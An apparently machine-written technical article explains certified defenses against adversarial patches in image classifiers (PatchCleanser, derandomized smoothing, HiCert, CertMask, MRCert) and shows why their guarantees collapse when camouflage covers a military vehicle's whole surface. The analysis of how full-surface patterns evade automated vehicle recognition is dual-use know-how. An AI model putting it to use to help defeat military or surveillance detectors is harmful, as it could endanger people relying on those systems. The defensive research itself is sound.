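# Certified Patch Defenses and Military Vehicles Camouflaged over Their Whole Surface

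## What a patch certificate promises and what a camouflaged vehicle changes

A certified patch defense runs an image-recognition model in a way that makes it possible to prove mathematically, for some pictures, that nobody can change the model's answer by altering a single small region, whatever they put there. The proof only covers regions up to a size the defender fixes beforehand, usually between 1 and 3 percent of the image in published tests. That limit suits a sticker on a road sign much better than a military vehicle, because a crew can paint the whole hull or hang a net over it, and the altered region then includes everything the camera records of the vehicle.

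An image classifier returns one label for a whole picture, such as "truck". An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Unlike a classifier, a detector can fail by drawing no box where there is a truck. Finding vehicles in a landscape is a job for a detector, but researchers developed patch certificates for classifiers first, and the definitions are easiest to state for classifiers because the right answer is a single label.

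### Patches, and defenses without proofs

An adversarial patch is a region of an image in which an attacker may set every pixel to any value to cause a wrong output. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made one that anybody could print. They optimised it over many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes they had never photographed, then placed the printed sticker on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled the scene "banana" with 97 percent confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99 percent confidence afterwards. They argued that a classifier must give one label to a scene that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick the most salient, and a patch can be more salient than any real object. Within two years other groups had built patches that made detectors miss objects, although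 Brown, Mané and colleagues had expected a detector to label the sticker a toaster and still process the rest of the scene normally.

A small patch can fool a classifier. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a 42×42-pixel square near the corner of a 299×299 photograph, about 2 percent of its area and clear of the main object. When they tailored the square to one photograph and one position, the classifier Inception v3 gave a wrong label in 98 percent of trials. Those squares used pixel values outside the range of any real image. A patch limited to ordinary colours and applied to photographs it was not made for still caused a wrong label in 78.9 percent of trials.

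The early defenses cleaned up a picture before passing it to the classifier. Digital Watermarking blanks out dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive. Local Gradient Smoothing damps the image wherever neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to do inside a patch. Both worked reasonably well against patches optimised against the classifier alone. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, optimised patches against the classifier and the cleaning step together. They could include the smoothing in the gradient calculation. The blanking step has no usable gradient, so they applied it when computing the output but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing how to improve the patch. Under 42×42 patches, accuracy fell from 78 to 14 percent for the smoothing defense and from 56 to 13 percent for the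 watermarking one, even though the attacker could place the patch only in a corner.

A good test result for such defenses shows only that they work against the attacks somebody has tried. This problem still motivates recent work. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) say they want a proof because unproven defenses are routinely broken.

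### The threat model in symbols

A proof has to say what it is a proof against. The threat model is the exact set of changes to an image that a defense assumes an attacker can make. For patches, nearly everyone writes it in the same way. Let x be the clean image and x' the image after the attack. Then

x' = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x''

where x'' is an image of the attacker's choosing, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and r is a grid of zeros and ones with the same width and height as the picture. Where r is 1, the clean pixel survives. Where r is 0, the attacker's pixel replaces it. The attacker picks r from a set R of allowed regions. This is the convention of Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, the best-known defense that works by masking parts of the image. Some papers put the ones inside the patch instead, which swaps r and 1 − r and changes nothing else.

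The formula packs in three separate assumptions, and they differ a great deal in how generous they are to the attacker.

Nothing restricts x'', so the patch may hold any content, such as noise, a picture of a toaster or a flat grey. A 32×32-pixel patch has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which gives roughly 10 to the power of 7,400 ways to fill it. No test could try them all, so a proof has to cover them without checking each one.

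The attacker can also place the patch anywhere in the image. R contains one grid for every position where the square fits, so a 32×32 square on a 224×224 image has 193 × 193, or 37,249, possible positions. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) states explicitly that these include positions on top of the object itself.

The size and shape, by contrast, are fixed. R usually contains only squares of one stated size, and the defender must know that size in advance because the defense is built around it. Overestimating the size is safe because the set already includes any patch that fits inside the square, whatever its shape, since the attacker may fill the leftover pixels of x'' with copies of the clean ones. The PatchCleanser paper lists among its limitations that robustness suffers if the defender underestimates the patch's size or shape.

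The attacker may make any change anywhere inside a box whose dimensions the defender has chosen, but cannot change anything outside it.

### Certificates, and two kinds of accuracy

A certificate is a proof that the defended model's output on a given image stays correct under every change the threat model allows. Let D be the defended model and y the correct label. The image x has a certificate if D(x') = y for every x' that the formula can produce with some r in R and some x''. Levine and Feizi (2020) stress in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* that no future attack within the threat model can break the guarantee.

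Two numbers describe a certified defense. Clean accuracy is the defended model's accuracy on unattacked images. Certified accuracy is the fraction of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a stated patch size. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy and can be much lower. The original certified defense, by Chiang and colleagues, reached at best 30.3 percent certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a clean accuracy of 47.8 percent. PatchCleanser later reached 62.1 percent certified accuracy and 83.9 percent clean accuracy on the much harder ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, against a patch covering 2 percent of the image.

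High clean accuracy is not evidence of high certified accuracy. Saxena and colleagues put an ordinarily trained network inside PatchCleanser and tested it on German traffic signs. It classified 96.1 percent of the clean signs correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 4.8 percent. The proof required the network to recognise signs whose central symbol was hidden, and a 30 speed-limit sign looks like an 80 when the digits are hidden. Training on partly hidden signs raised certified accuracy to 60.0 percent.

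Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under attacks in R. When an image fails to get a certificate, the method could not prove that the prediction is robust, but a successful attack may or may not exist. Certificates also leave open whether attacks outside R would succeed. A certificate for 32×32 squares doesn't establish whether the model would answer correctly when the patch is a 33×33 square or when paint covers a vehicle's whole hull.

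For vehicles, it also matters whether a certificate guarantees the right answer or only an alarm. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls the alarm-only guarantee certified detection, where "detection" means noticing an attack, not finding objects. This guarantee is easier to prove, but an attacker can set off the alarm until the system is useless.

The standard PatchCleanser check starts its proof from a clean, labelled test image and determines what an attacker could do to it. A camera in use, however, may deliver an image that someone has already attacked. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved that masking checks like this one, when applied to whatever image arrives, can never certify an image in which the patch has fooled the underlying classifier, even if the clean original would have passed. Their own method can certify some of these images under the same threat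 model, in which the patch covers a region of predefined shape and size.

### Where the customary sizes came from

Researchers usually scale ImageNet photographs to 224×224 pixels. The customary patches are squares covering 1, 2 and 3 percent of the image, or about 22, 32 and 39 pixels a side. CIFAR-10 images are only 32×32 pixels, and the customary patches are squares of 2×2 and 5×5 pixels, which cover about 0.4 and 2.4 percent of the image.

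The 2 percent figure comes from LaVAN. The early unproven defenses were tested against LaVAN's 42×42 square, Chiang and colleagues broke those defenses with a patch of the same size, and Levine and Feizi used that size for their ImageNet certificates. The CIFAR-10 squares come from Chiang's experiments. By 2020 the PatchGuard paper used all five sizes, and PatchCleanser kept them.

Patch sizes have barely changed since. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, test exactly these five sizes, which they say they chose because earlier papers had used them. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, use patches covering 2 percent of the image on ImageNet and 2.4 percent on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with more classes. The MRCert experiments of October 2026 use squares of 16 and 32 pixels on 224×224 images, or 0.5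 and 2 percent. The traffic-sign study, from November 2026, uses 2.4 percent. Some papers add larger patches as a stress test, but their main results are for small ones.

One good reason for this is comparison with earlier work, since two defenses tested at different sizes are hard to rank. The other is the assumption that an attacker uses something like a sticker. Saxena and colleagues have in mind small printed stickers on or near a sign. Han and colleagues say that attackers keep patches to between 1 and 5 percent of the image to avoid being noticed. Chiang and colleagues make a slightly different argument that is more relevant here. They argue that a physical attacker alters an object with stickers or paint, and that the object may fill only a small part of the picture, so the attacker controls a limited number of pixels. Because this limit comes from the object's size in the frame, it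 would allow an attacker to paint the whole object if it were far enough away.

The patch sizes of 1, 2 and 3 percent are benchmark settings, and they don't match physical stickers very well. Nobody chose them by measuring what an attacker can carry or glue. LaVAN describes a digital attack and states that it does not attempt a physical one. It also notes that the printable patches of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10 percent of the image to work in about 90 percent of conditions, and about 35 percent when disguised as something innocent. Patches of the benchmark sizes are still worth defending against, since a 3 percent patch makes an undefended ResNet-50, another standard classifier, wrong on 99.9 percent of ImageNet pictures in the PatchGuard tests. But that result gives no reason to think that attackers will stop at 3 percent.

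### A pattern over the whole vehicle

Full-surface camouflage is a pattern painted on, wrapped around or draped over all or nearly all of a vehicle's visible surface. Armies have used it against human observers for more than a century, and researchers now also compute patterns meant to defeat object detectors. The certification literature mentions the military case, at least in passing. Zhou and colleagues (2025) illustrate masking with a photograph of a military aircraft that somebody might paint to get it past automated inspection, but the region they certify on ImageNet is the usual 2 percent of the image.

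Of the three assumptions, such a pattern breaks only the limit on size and shape. A vehicle whose outline fills 15 percent of the picture presents a region five times as large as the largest customary one, and the outline is not a square. A net enlarges the region slightly, because it hangs past the edges of the hull and covers some of the ground. The assumption about content still holds, because paint comes in a limited range of colours and cannot change from one photograph to the next, so a painter has far less freedom than the formula allows. The assumption about location also holds, since the proof covers a region anywhere in the frame.

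Raising the limit on patch size would not fix this failure. Chiang and colleagues argued that patch defenses are possible because a small patch leaves enough of the object uncovered for the model to recognise it. In the formula, what remains is r ⊙ x, the part of the picture that the attacker cannot change. With full-surface camouflage, r is zero on every pixel of the vehicle, so r ⊙ x contains only the background. The vehicle also arrives already painted, so an operator has only the attacked image x' and never the clean image x from which the standard proof starts.

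The definitions allow a defender to enlarge R until it includes the vehicle's entire outline. The formula stays the same, and a proof for the larger set would be just as valid. It remains open whether any image could still be certified, and what the certificate would guarantee when the attacker can change every pixel except those showing grass and sky.

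## Masking defenses: why a larger patch means hiding more of the image

Masking defenses blank out parts of a picture and compare the labels that a classifier gives to what is left. If a blank square covers the whole adversarial patch, only clean pixels remain. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the defense tries squares all over the picture, each large enough to hide the whole patch. The proof therefore depends on the size of the patch. PatchCleanser best illustrates the effect of patch size because the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

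### How PatchCleanser arrives at a label

PatchCleanser wraps around an existing classifier, F, without changing its design. Most earlier certified defenses needed special networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture. Xiang and colleagues report that the best of those networks reached about 55 percent clean accuracy on ImageNet. PatchCleanser's accuracy is much higher because it uses a Vision Transformer (ViT), a standard network that processes a picture as a grid of small blocks.

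A mask is a grid of zeros and ones, with zeros where it blanks out the picture. A mask set M is covering if, for every allowed patch, at least one mask in M hides the patch completely. In the notation of the threat model, for every region r in R there is a mask c in M with c[i,j] ≤ r[i,j] at every pixel. The default set has 36 square masks, in six positions across and six down.

In the first round, the algorithm applies each mask to the picture, one at a time, and collects 36 labels. If they are all the same, it returns that label and stops. This happens with most clean pictures, since a dog, for example, is usually still recognisable with one part hidden.

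If the predictions on the masked images disagree, the image may contain a patch. The classifier should predict the true label when a mask hides the patch, but under the other masks it may predict whatever label the attacker wants. A majority vote is unreliable because most masks miss a small patch, so the attacker may control most of the predictions.

So the algorithm runs a second round. It takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, leaves it in place and adds every mask in the set, one at a time. If all 36 doubly masked pictures get the same label, the algorithm returns that label. It must be the label from the first round, because one of the 36 additions is the same mask again, which changes nothing. If the labels differ, the algorithm discards the first mask and moves on to the next. If it runs out of such masks, it returns the majority label.

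Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a dog and a patch that changes the label to "cat". Most masks leave the patch exposed and give "cat". One mask hides it and gives "dog", and another fails to hide it but happens to give "fox". When the algorithm tests the "fox" mask, one of the second masks hides the patch and the label changes, so the algorithm rejects "fox". The "dog" mask already hides the patch, so a second mask only covers a bit more of a clean picture. The label stays "dog" all 36 times, and the algorithm returns it.

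### Why two-mask correctness is enough

The certificate rests on a condition that the defender can check on a clean, labelled test picture x without simulating any attack. Two-mask correctness means that

F(x ⊙ a ⊙ b) = y for every a and b in M,

where y is the true label. The two masks may be the same one, so the condition includes every single mask too. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs and 36 singles, or 666 masked pictures, and the classifier has to get all of them right.

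Suppose x passes, and an attacker then adds an allowed patch to produce x'. Let c be the mask in M that hides this patch. Then x' ⊙ c and x ⊙ c are identical, because x' and x differ only where c blanks them out. The rest of the proof covers the three ways the algorithm can return a label.

- The 36 first-round labels all agree. One of them comes from c, and two-mask correctness makes that one y. The shared label is therefore y.
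- A label that differs from the majority passes the second round. Suppose it were wrong, and came from some mask b. The second round adds c on top of b, which hides the patch and leaves x ⊙ b ⊙ c, a clean picture with two masks. Its label is y. The doubly masked pictures then can't all agree on a wrong label, so the algorithm would have discarded b.
- Nothing passes the second round and the algorithm returns the majority label. Suppose the majority were wrong. Then c gave y and was in the minority, so the algorithm tested it. Every doubly masked picture that includes c is clean and gets the label y, so c would have passed and the algorithm would have returned y already.

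The argument requires only that c exists and that the classifier is right about what c leaves visible. It does not depend on what the patch contains or how the attacker found it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so PatchCleanser may also withstand attacks on images it can't certify. To estimate how often it does, Xiang and colleagues attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It could certify 63.6 percent of them, and it classified 77.2 percent correctly under a weak attack and 69.9 percent under a stronger one. Its accuracy against the best possible attack therefore lies between 63.6 and 69.9 percent, which means the certified figure is at most 6.3 percentage points too low.

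### How wide the masks have to be

Take one axis first. The picture is n pixels wide, the patch is p pixels wide, and the defender can afford k mask positions. Xiang and colleagues set the step s from one mask to the next, and the mask width m, as follows:

s = ceil((n − p + 1)/k)

m = p + s − 1

In a row of n pixels, a patch p pixels wide can start at any of n − p + 1 pixels. The defender divides these starting points among k masks, giving each mask s consecutive ones. To cover the patch at any of its s starting points, a mask must be s − 1 pixels wider than the patch. For a two-dimensional image, the defender does the same along both axes and gets k × k masks.

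A 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture has 193 possible starting points along each side. With k = 6, dividing by 6 and rounding up gives a spacing of s = 33 pixels and a mask width of m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels. The masks begin at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to stay inside the picture. Each mask is twice as wide as the patch and hides four times its area. Because the certificate needs two masks at once, the classifier has to cope with losing up to 16 percent of the image to protect against a patch that covers 2 percent of it.

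The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, along with the certified accuracy that Xiang and colleagues measured on ImageNet in 2022, using a ViT and 36 masks in every case.

| Patch side (pixels) | Image share | Mask side (pixels) | Most that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1% | 55 | 12% | 66.4% |
| 32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39 | 3% | 69 | 19% | 59.0% |
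| 64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |
| 192 | 73% | 197 | 97% | at most 0.1% |

Two masks hide the most when they sit in opposite corners. At a patch size of 112 pixels, this leaves two 94-pixel squares visible in the other corners, together about 35 percent of the image. At 192 pixels, the visible squares are 27 pixels a side.

More computation helps with small patches but hardly at all with large ones. If the defender tried every possible position, s would be 1 and each mask would be exactly as wide as the patch. The most that two masks can hide would then fall from 16 to 4 percent of the image for a 32-pixel patch, but only from 97 to 96 percent for a 192-pixel patch. The mask can never be narrower than the patch, and a 192-pixel patch already takes up nearly all of its mask.

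Even with its default budget of 36 masks, PatchCleanser needed 672 milliseconds per picture on the authors' hardware, compared with about 17 for a plain ViT.

### What happens to accuracy as the patch grows

PatchCleanser loses 7 points of certified accuracy when the patch grows from 1 to 3 percent of the image. A paper that reports only the customary sizes can therefore give the impression that size doesn't matter much. Outside that range, against a patch covering a quarter of the image, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet drops to 20.5 percent. Even that was remarkable in 2022, when two of the leading voting defenses had already fallen to zero at 96 pixels.

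Clean accuracy holds up longer than certified accuracy. It is still above 80 percent at 112 pixels, where certified accuracy has lost two thirds of its value, but it falls to 0.1 percent at 192 pixels, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. On a clean picture, the algorithm can often return the right label even when some of the 36 labels are wrong, whereas the certificate requires all 666 to be right. At 112 pixels one mask hides 34 percent of the picture, and a good classifier can usually manage with the rest. At 192 pixels one mask hides 77 percent, and the masks have so little room to move that all 36 hide the same central square, 170 pixels on a side, so the middle of the photograph never reaches the classifier.

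With a patch a quarter the size of the image, PatchCleanser still works on unattacked images but can guarantee little about attacked ones. Clean accuracy alone is therefore a misleading measure of how well it copes with a patch that large.

Certified accuracy doesn't depend only on how much of the image is hidden. In one experiment, Xiang and colleagues kept the patch at 32 pixels but cut the number of masks to four, which saved most of the running time. By the formula, each mask then has to be 128 pixels wide, and two of them can hide 63 percent of the image. That share is nearly the same as for the 112-pixel patch, yet certified accuracy was 44.3 percent instead of 20.5. A likely reason is that the classifier has to label the image correctly under only ten combinations of masks, and none of the masks is centered on the image.

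Certified accuracy also depends on how the classifier is trained. Cutout training blanks out random squares in each picture, in this case two squares of 128 pixels. For a ResNet, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6 to 53.0 percent at the 2 percent patch size. On a set of photographed house numbers, it rose from 0.9 to 65.3 percent, while clean accuracy barely changed. The ViT gained much less on ImageNet, from 59.4 to 62.1 percent, because it already handled partly hidden pictures fairly well.

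Greedy Cutout, which Aniruddha Saha and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the random squares with masks that a quick search finds especially damaging. Lyu and colleagues cite 64.9 percent for a version of it at the 2 percent size, a gain of under 3 points over ordinary Cutout. This kind of training teaches a network to use whatever remains visible, but it doesn't change how much the masks must hide.

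### Getting the size or shape wrong

Since the defender has to choose p before seeing any attack, it is worth asking what a wrong choice costs.

Overestimating the patch size is safe but lowers certified accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues assumed that a 32 × 32 pixel patch was up to four times its actual area, clean accuracy hardly changed and certified accuracy fell gradually. At four times the area, the defense uses the masks for a 64 × 64 pixel patch, so its certified accuracy is the same as for a patch of that size, 46.1 percent instead of 62.1. That still beat the best earlier defense, which certified 26.0 percent with the size known exactly.

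Not knowing the patch's shape lowers certified accuracy even more. One percent of the image is about 502 pixels, which could be a 22 × 22 square or a strip two pixels high across the full width. To allow for any rectangle of that area, the defense uses masks designed around six shapes. Any rectangle up to 5 pixels high fits inside a 5 × 224 strip. One between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 wide, so it fits inside 12 × 83. The remaining shapes (23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5) cover taller rectangles in the same way. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy fell from 68.2 percent for a 1 percent square to 49.8 percent for any 1 percent rectangle. This drop is almost as large as the one from enlarging a square patch from 1 to 8 percent of the image.

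Splitting the patch also lowers certified accuracy, which on the same sample was 63.2 percent against one 2 percent square but 45.8 percent against two 1 percent squares. To defend against two patches, each "mask" in the set has to be a pair of masks, and the certificate needs two pairs, or four masks in all.

Underestimating the patch size by even one pixel removes the guarantee entirely. With masks designed for a 32-pixel patch, the first mask hides pixels 0 to 63 and the second hides pixels 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch on pixels 32 to 64 extends one pixel past the right edge of the first mask and one pixel past the left edge of the second. The other masks leave more of it exposed. No mask c hides the whole patch, and all three parts of the proof rely on c.

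Even so, an attacker probably can't do much with a one-pixel sliver showing next to a mask. But if a painted vehicle is much larger than the masks, every masked picture contains a good deal of paint. If the pattern is effective, all 36 first-round labels may agree on a wrong answer, and the algorithm then returns it without running the second round. To an operator, this would look exactly like the normal result for a clean picture.

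### Settling for an alert

A defense can hide less of the image if it only detects an attack, without trying to recover the right label. Minority Reports, a 2020 defense by Michael McCoyd and colleagues, moves a single mask over the picture and raises an alert when the labels differ. Its proof needs only single masks. If every singly masked version of the clean picture gets the right label, then any patch that produces a wrong label on the unmasked picture must make the labels differ, because the mask that hides the patch restores the right label.

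Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports with the same ViT and masks as PatchCleanser. The best certified figure for Minority Reports against a 2 percent patch was 74.3 percent. The defense can be tuned to raise more or fewer alerts, however, and the setting that produced this figure lowered clean accuracy. When they tuned it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84 percent, its certified figure also roughly matched PatchCleanser's, at around 60 percent.

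HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends the alert-only approach. Ordinary one-mask checks can't certify a picture if even one masked version gets a wrong label. HiCert can still certify it if the classifier's confidence in any wrong label is below a threshold, such as 0.8. In exchange, it has to raise an alert whenever a masked version gets a different label from the unmasked picture, or gets the same label with confidence below the threshold.

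The proof again uses the mask that hides the patch, since the masked picture is identical before and after the attack. If the model labels this picture correctly, the label differs from the attacker's and HiCert raises an alert. If the label is wrong, its confidence is below the threshold, so HiCert raises an alert even if the label matches the attacker's.

With a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, HiCert certified 82.0 percent of pictures at a threshold of 0.8, using a classifier with a clean accuracy of 82.5 percent. The ordinary one-mask check certified 69.3 percent with the same classifier. But HiCert also raised an alert on 48.6 percent of the clean pictures that the classifier got right, compared with 16.0 percent for the ordinary check. Only 42.4 percent of all pictures had a certificate and passed without an alert. At a threshold of 1, HiCert certifies every picture and raises an alert on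 every picture, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so a certified rate of this kind means little without the false-alert rate.

The HiCert paper also tested patches from 16 to 112 pixels. With a masked autoencoder, a network pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures, HiCert at 112 pixels kept more than 90 percent of its 16-pixel certified accuracy, for a certified accuracy of at least 74 percent on ImageNet. The ordinary one-mask check kept 65.6 percent of its 16-pixel certified accuracy, which left it at about 47 percent on ImageNet. HiCert kept less with other combinations of network and dataset, such as 62.7 percent with a ViT on CIFAR-100.

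These curves show certified accuracy but not false alerts, so we can't tell how much of HiCert's advantage at 112 pixels comes from an alarm that goes off more often. The alarm probably does go off more often, since larger masks change more labels and lower more confidences. The ordinary check is easier to compare with PatchCleanser, and its certified accuracy is far higher at the same patch size, 47 percent against 20.5. The networks differ, but some of the gap must come from needing one mask instead of two. The ordinary check still loses a third of its certificates as the patch grows, for the same reason as PatchCleanser.

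Zhou and colleagues also attacked the pictures that had failed the ordinary one-mask check. With a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, they produced a wrong label without triggering the alert for almost all of these pictures. On traffic signs, they succeeded with more than a quarter. So on ImageNet, at least, pictures without a certificate were usually vulnerable to an undetected attack.

### CertMask and the single round

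*CertMask*, by Lyu and colleagues, reports results that seem to solve the problem of size. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 77.6, 75.5 and 74.0 percent for patches covering 1, 2 and 3 percent of the pixels, more than 10 points above PatchCleanser each time. In tests with patches from 30 to 130 pixels, it reports certified accuracy of about 66.8 percent at the largest size, with clean accuracy above 80 percent.

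Their method uses one round of masks, arranged so that at least six of them hide any allowed patch. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it returns that label, on the assumption that it came from the six masks that hid the patch. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

Their four theorems concern where the masks go and how many the defender needs. None of them proves that the final vote is right, and it can be wrong. By their formula, a 32-pixel patch with 48-pixel masks calls for 1,176 masks. Suppose six of them hide the patch, and the classifier labels those six pictures "truck". The patch makes it label all but one of the other masked pictures "tree", and the remaining one stays "truck". "Truck" then appears seven times, so no label appears exactly six times and the majority rule returns "tree". This can happen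 even if the classifier is right on every singly masked version of the clean picture. PatchCleanser uses its second round to deal with such cases.

I would be wrong to compare the 75.5 percent directly with PatchCleanser's 62.1.

The figure is much closer to Minority Reports' best result of 74.3 percent, about what one would expect from a check that uses one mask at a time.

The results for large patches are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A mask that hides a 130-pixel patch must be at least 130 pixels wide. In a separate test of mask width, Lyu and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell from 76 percent with 40-pixel masks to 62 percent with 120-pixel ones. Wider masks should do worse still, but they report 66.8 percent for the 130-pixel patch. They attribute PatchCleanser's steeper decline to large patches escaping its "randomized" masks, although those masks sit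 at fixed positions and hide every patch up to the assumed size. CertMask also needs to know the patch's dimensions, and Lyu and colleagues leave unknown sizes to future work.

### MRCert and the cost of a stricter certificate

In 2024, Chong Xiang and other colleagues followed PatchCleanser with PatchCURE, which mainly aims to reduce running time. In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 experiments for MRCert, PatchCURE certified 63.5 percent of ImageNet images against a 16-pixel patch and 53.4 percent against a 32-pixel patch. It certified none against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels, each covering less than 5 percent of the image.

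PatchCleanser's check fails on pictures that already contain a successful patch because masking the patch changes the label. MRCert instead looks for a mask that hides the patch, then checks that the label stays the same under every choice of three more masks. It needs the extra masks because the proof has to allow for a second patch on top of the first. The classifier must be right under every combination of four masks to guarantee in advance that a clean picture and all its patched versions will get certificates.

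Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures and examined those where the patch fooled the unprotected classifier. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1 percent of them at 16 pixels and 24.8 percent at 32 pixels, where PatchCURE certified none. The advance guarantee, computed from clean pictures, held for 38.7 percent at 16 pixels and 15.6 percent at 32, so doubling the side of a very small patch eliminated more than half of these guarantees. Zhou and colleagues did not test larger patches.

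A better classifier would not extend the four-mask guarantee to large patches. The four masks can sit in the four corners of the image, and once each is half as wide as the image, together they cover all of it. The classifier would then have to label a blank image correctly, which it could do for at most one class. With six mask positions along each axis, the masks reach this size once the patch is 90 pixels wide and covers 16 percent of the image. With unlimited computing, they reach it at 112 pixels, or 25 percent of the image.

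## Voting defenses: the patch size beyond which no vote can be certified

Voting defenses have the classifier label small parts of an image separately, then return the most common label. A small patch appears in only a few parts, so it can change only a few votes. If the correct label leads by more votes than the patch can overturn, the result is certified. Counting the votes a patch can change also gives the exact patch size beyond which no image can be certified.

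### How derandomized smoothing counts votes

The best-known voting defense is derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020. It keeps a vertical strip s pixels wide, blanks out the rest of the picture, and has a neural network trained on such strips label what remains. Then it moves the strip one pixel to the right and repeats. A picture w pixels wide gives w strips, because a strip that runs off the right edge continues at the left.

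An earlier method by the same two researchers kept a few pixels scattered at random. On MNIST, a collection of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, the best version kept 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels, so the defense could only sample these choices, and its guarantees held only with high probability. A defense that keeps strips can easily try every one, which makes its certificate exact. On CIFAR-10, trying all strips instead of sampling them raised certified accuracy by about 7 points.

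Scattered pixels are also more likely than a block of the same size to land on a patch. With a 3×3 patch on an 8×8 image, four random pixels include at least one attacked pixel 46 percent of the time, whereas a 2×2 block overlaps the patch in only 25 percent of its positions.

For each strip, the network votes for every class whose score is above a threshold, so a strip can produce no vote or several. Many MNIST strips are entirely black, and letting the network abstain on them raised certified accuracy from 22 to 53 percent against a 5×5 patch. Abstaining made little difference on CIFAR-10, where even a narrow strip of a photograph has some content.

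Suppose an attacker adds a patch m pixels wide. A strip touches the patch if it starts in one of the patch's m columns or in one of the s − 1 columns to the left of the patch, so the patch touches m + s − 1 strips. For example, if the patch covers columns 100 to 131 and the strips are 25 pixels wide, the patch touches the 56 strips that start in columns 76 to 131. The patch doesn't change the other strips, so their votes stay the same.

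On each strip the patch touches, the most the attacker can do is remove a vote for the right label and add one for a rival. That reduces the lead by two. The right label y is therefore safe if

n(y) ≥ n(c) + 2(m + s − 1) for every other class c,

where n(c) is the number of votes for class c on the clean picture. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list of labels, so y needs one extra vote against any class listed before it.

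The defense can use square blocks, s pixels on a side, instead of strips. There is one block for each of the h × w pixels, and a patch touches (m + s − 1)² blocks, so the lead must be at least 2(m + s − 1)² votes.

The patch size m appears only in this final comparison, so derandomized smoothing labels a picture the same way whatever patch size the defender assumes. PatchCleanser, by contrast, needs wider masks for a larger patch. In derandomized smoothing, the lead determines the largest patch against which the label is certified. Levine and Feizi found that the best strip width on CIFAR-10 did not seem to depend on the patch size, and that certified accuracy was still high for a 9×9 patch, which covers about 8 percent of the image.

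### Where the votes run out

With w strips, the lead can't be larger than w. A certificate is therefore possible only if 2(m + s − 1) ≤ w, or

m ≤ w/2 − s + 1.

For an image 224 pixels wide and strips 25 pixels wide, the largest square patch a vote can be certified against is 88 pixels wide, or 15.4 percent of the image. The table shows how the required lead grows with patch size, below and above this limit.

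| Patch side (pixels) | Image share | Strips touched | Lead needed (votes) | Lead as a share of 224 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.0% | 56 | 112 | 50% |
| 42 | 3.5% | 66 | 132 | 59% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 88 | 176 | 79% |
| 88 | 15.4% | 112 | 224 | 100% |
| 96 | 18.4% | 120 | 240 | 107% (impossible) |

At 88 pixels, every strip would have to vote for the right label and none could vote for any other class. Because of the rule for ties, only pictures of the first class in the list could then be certified. Most pictures fail at much smaller patch sizes. The ordinary 2 percent patch already requires a lead of 50 percent, so at least half of the strips must give the right label, each from about a ninth of the picture.

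These figures are for 224-pixel images, but according to the PatchGuard paper by Xiang and colleagues, Levine and Feizi's released ImageNet model takes 299-pixel images. At that width, with the same 25-pixel strips, a 42-pixel patch requires a lead of 44 percent, and the limit is a patch 125 pixels wide, or 17.5 percent of the image's area. Levine and Feizi reported 44.6 percent clean accuracy and 13.9 percent certified accuracy for the 42-pixel patch. More than two thirds of the images the model classified correctly therefore lacked the necessary lead, although the patch covered only 2 percent of each image.

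The limit also fits Xiang and colleagues' later comparison in the PatchCleanser paper, where two of the leading voting defenses had zero certified accuracy against 96-pixel patches. With 25-pixel strips, a 96-pixel patch is 8 pixels past the limit on a 224-pixel image. On a 299-pixel image, a patch covering the same share of the image is 128 pixels wide, which is 3 pixels past the limit. Patches of this size are too large for a vote over 25-pixel strips to be certified, however the model is trained.

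Narrower strips raise the limit on patch size, but even with strips one pixel wide, the limit is half the width of the image, or 112 pixels out of 224. A square that size covers a quarter of the image. Narrow strips are also harder to recognise. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, widening the strips from 1 to 4 pixels raised clean accuracy from 73 to 84 percent and certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch from 51 to 58 percent. At 11 pixels, clean accuracy reached 92 percent, but certified accuracy fell to 45 percent because the patch touched too many strips.

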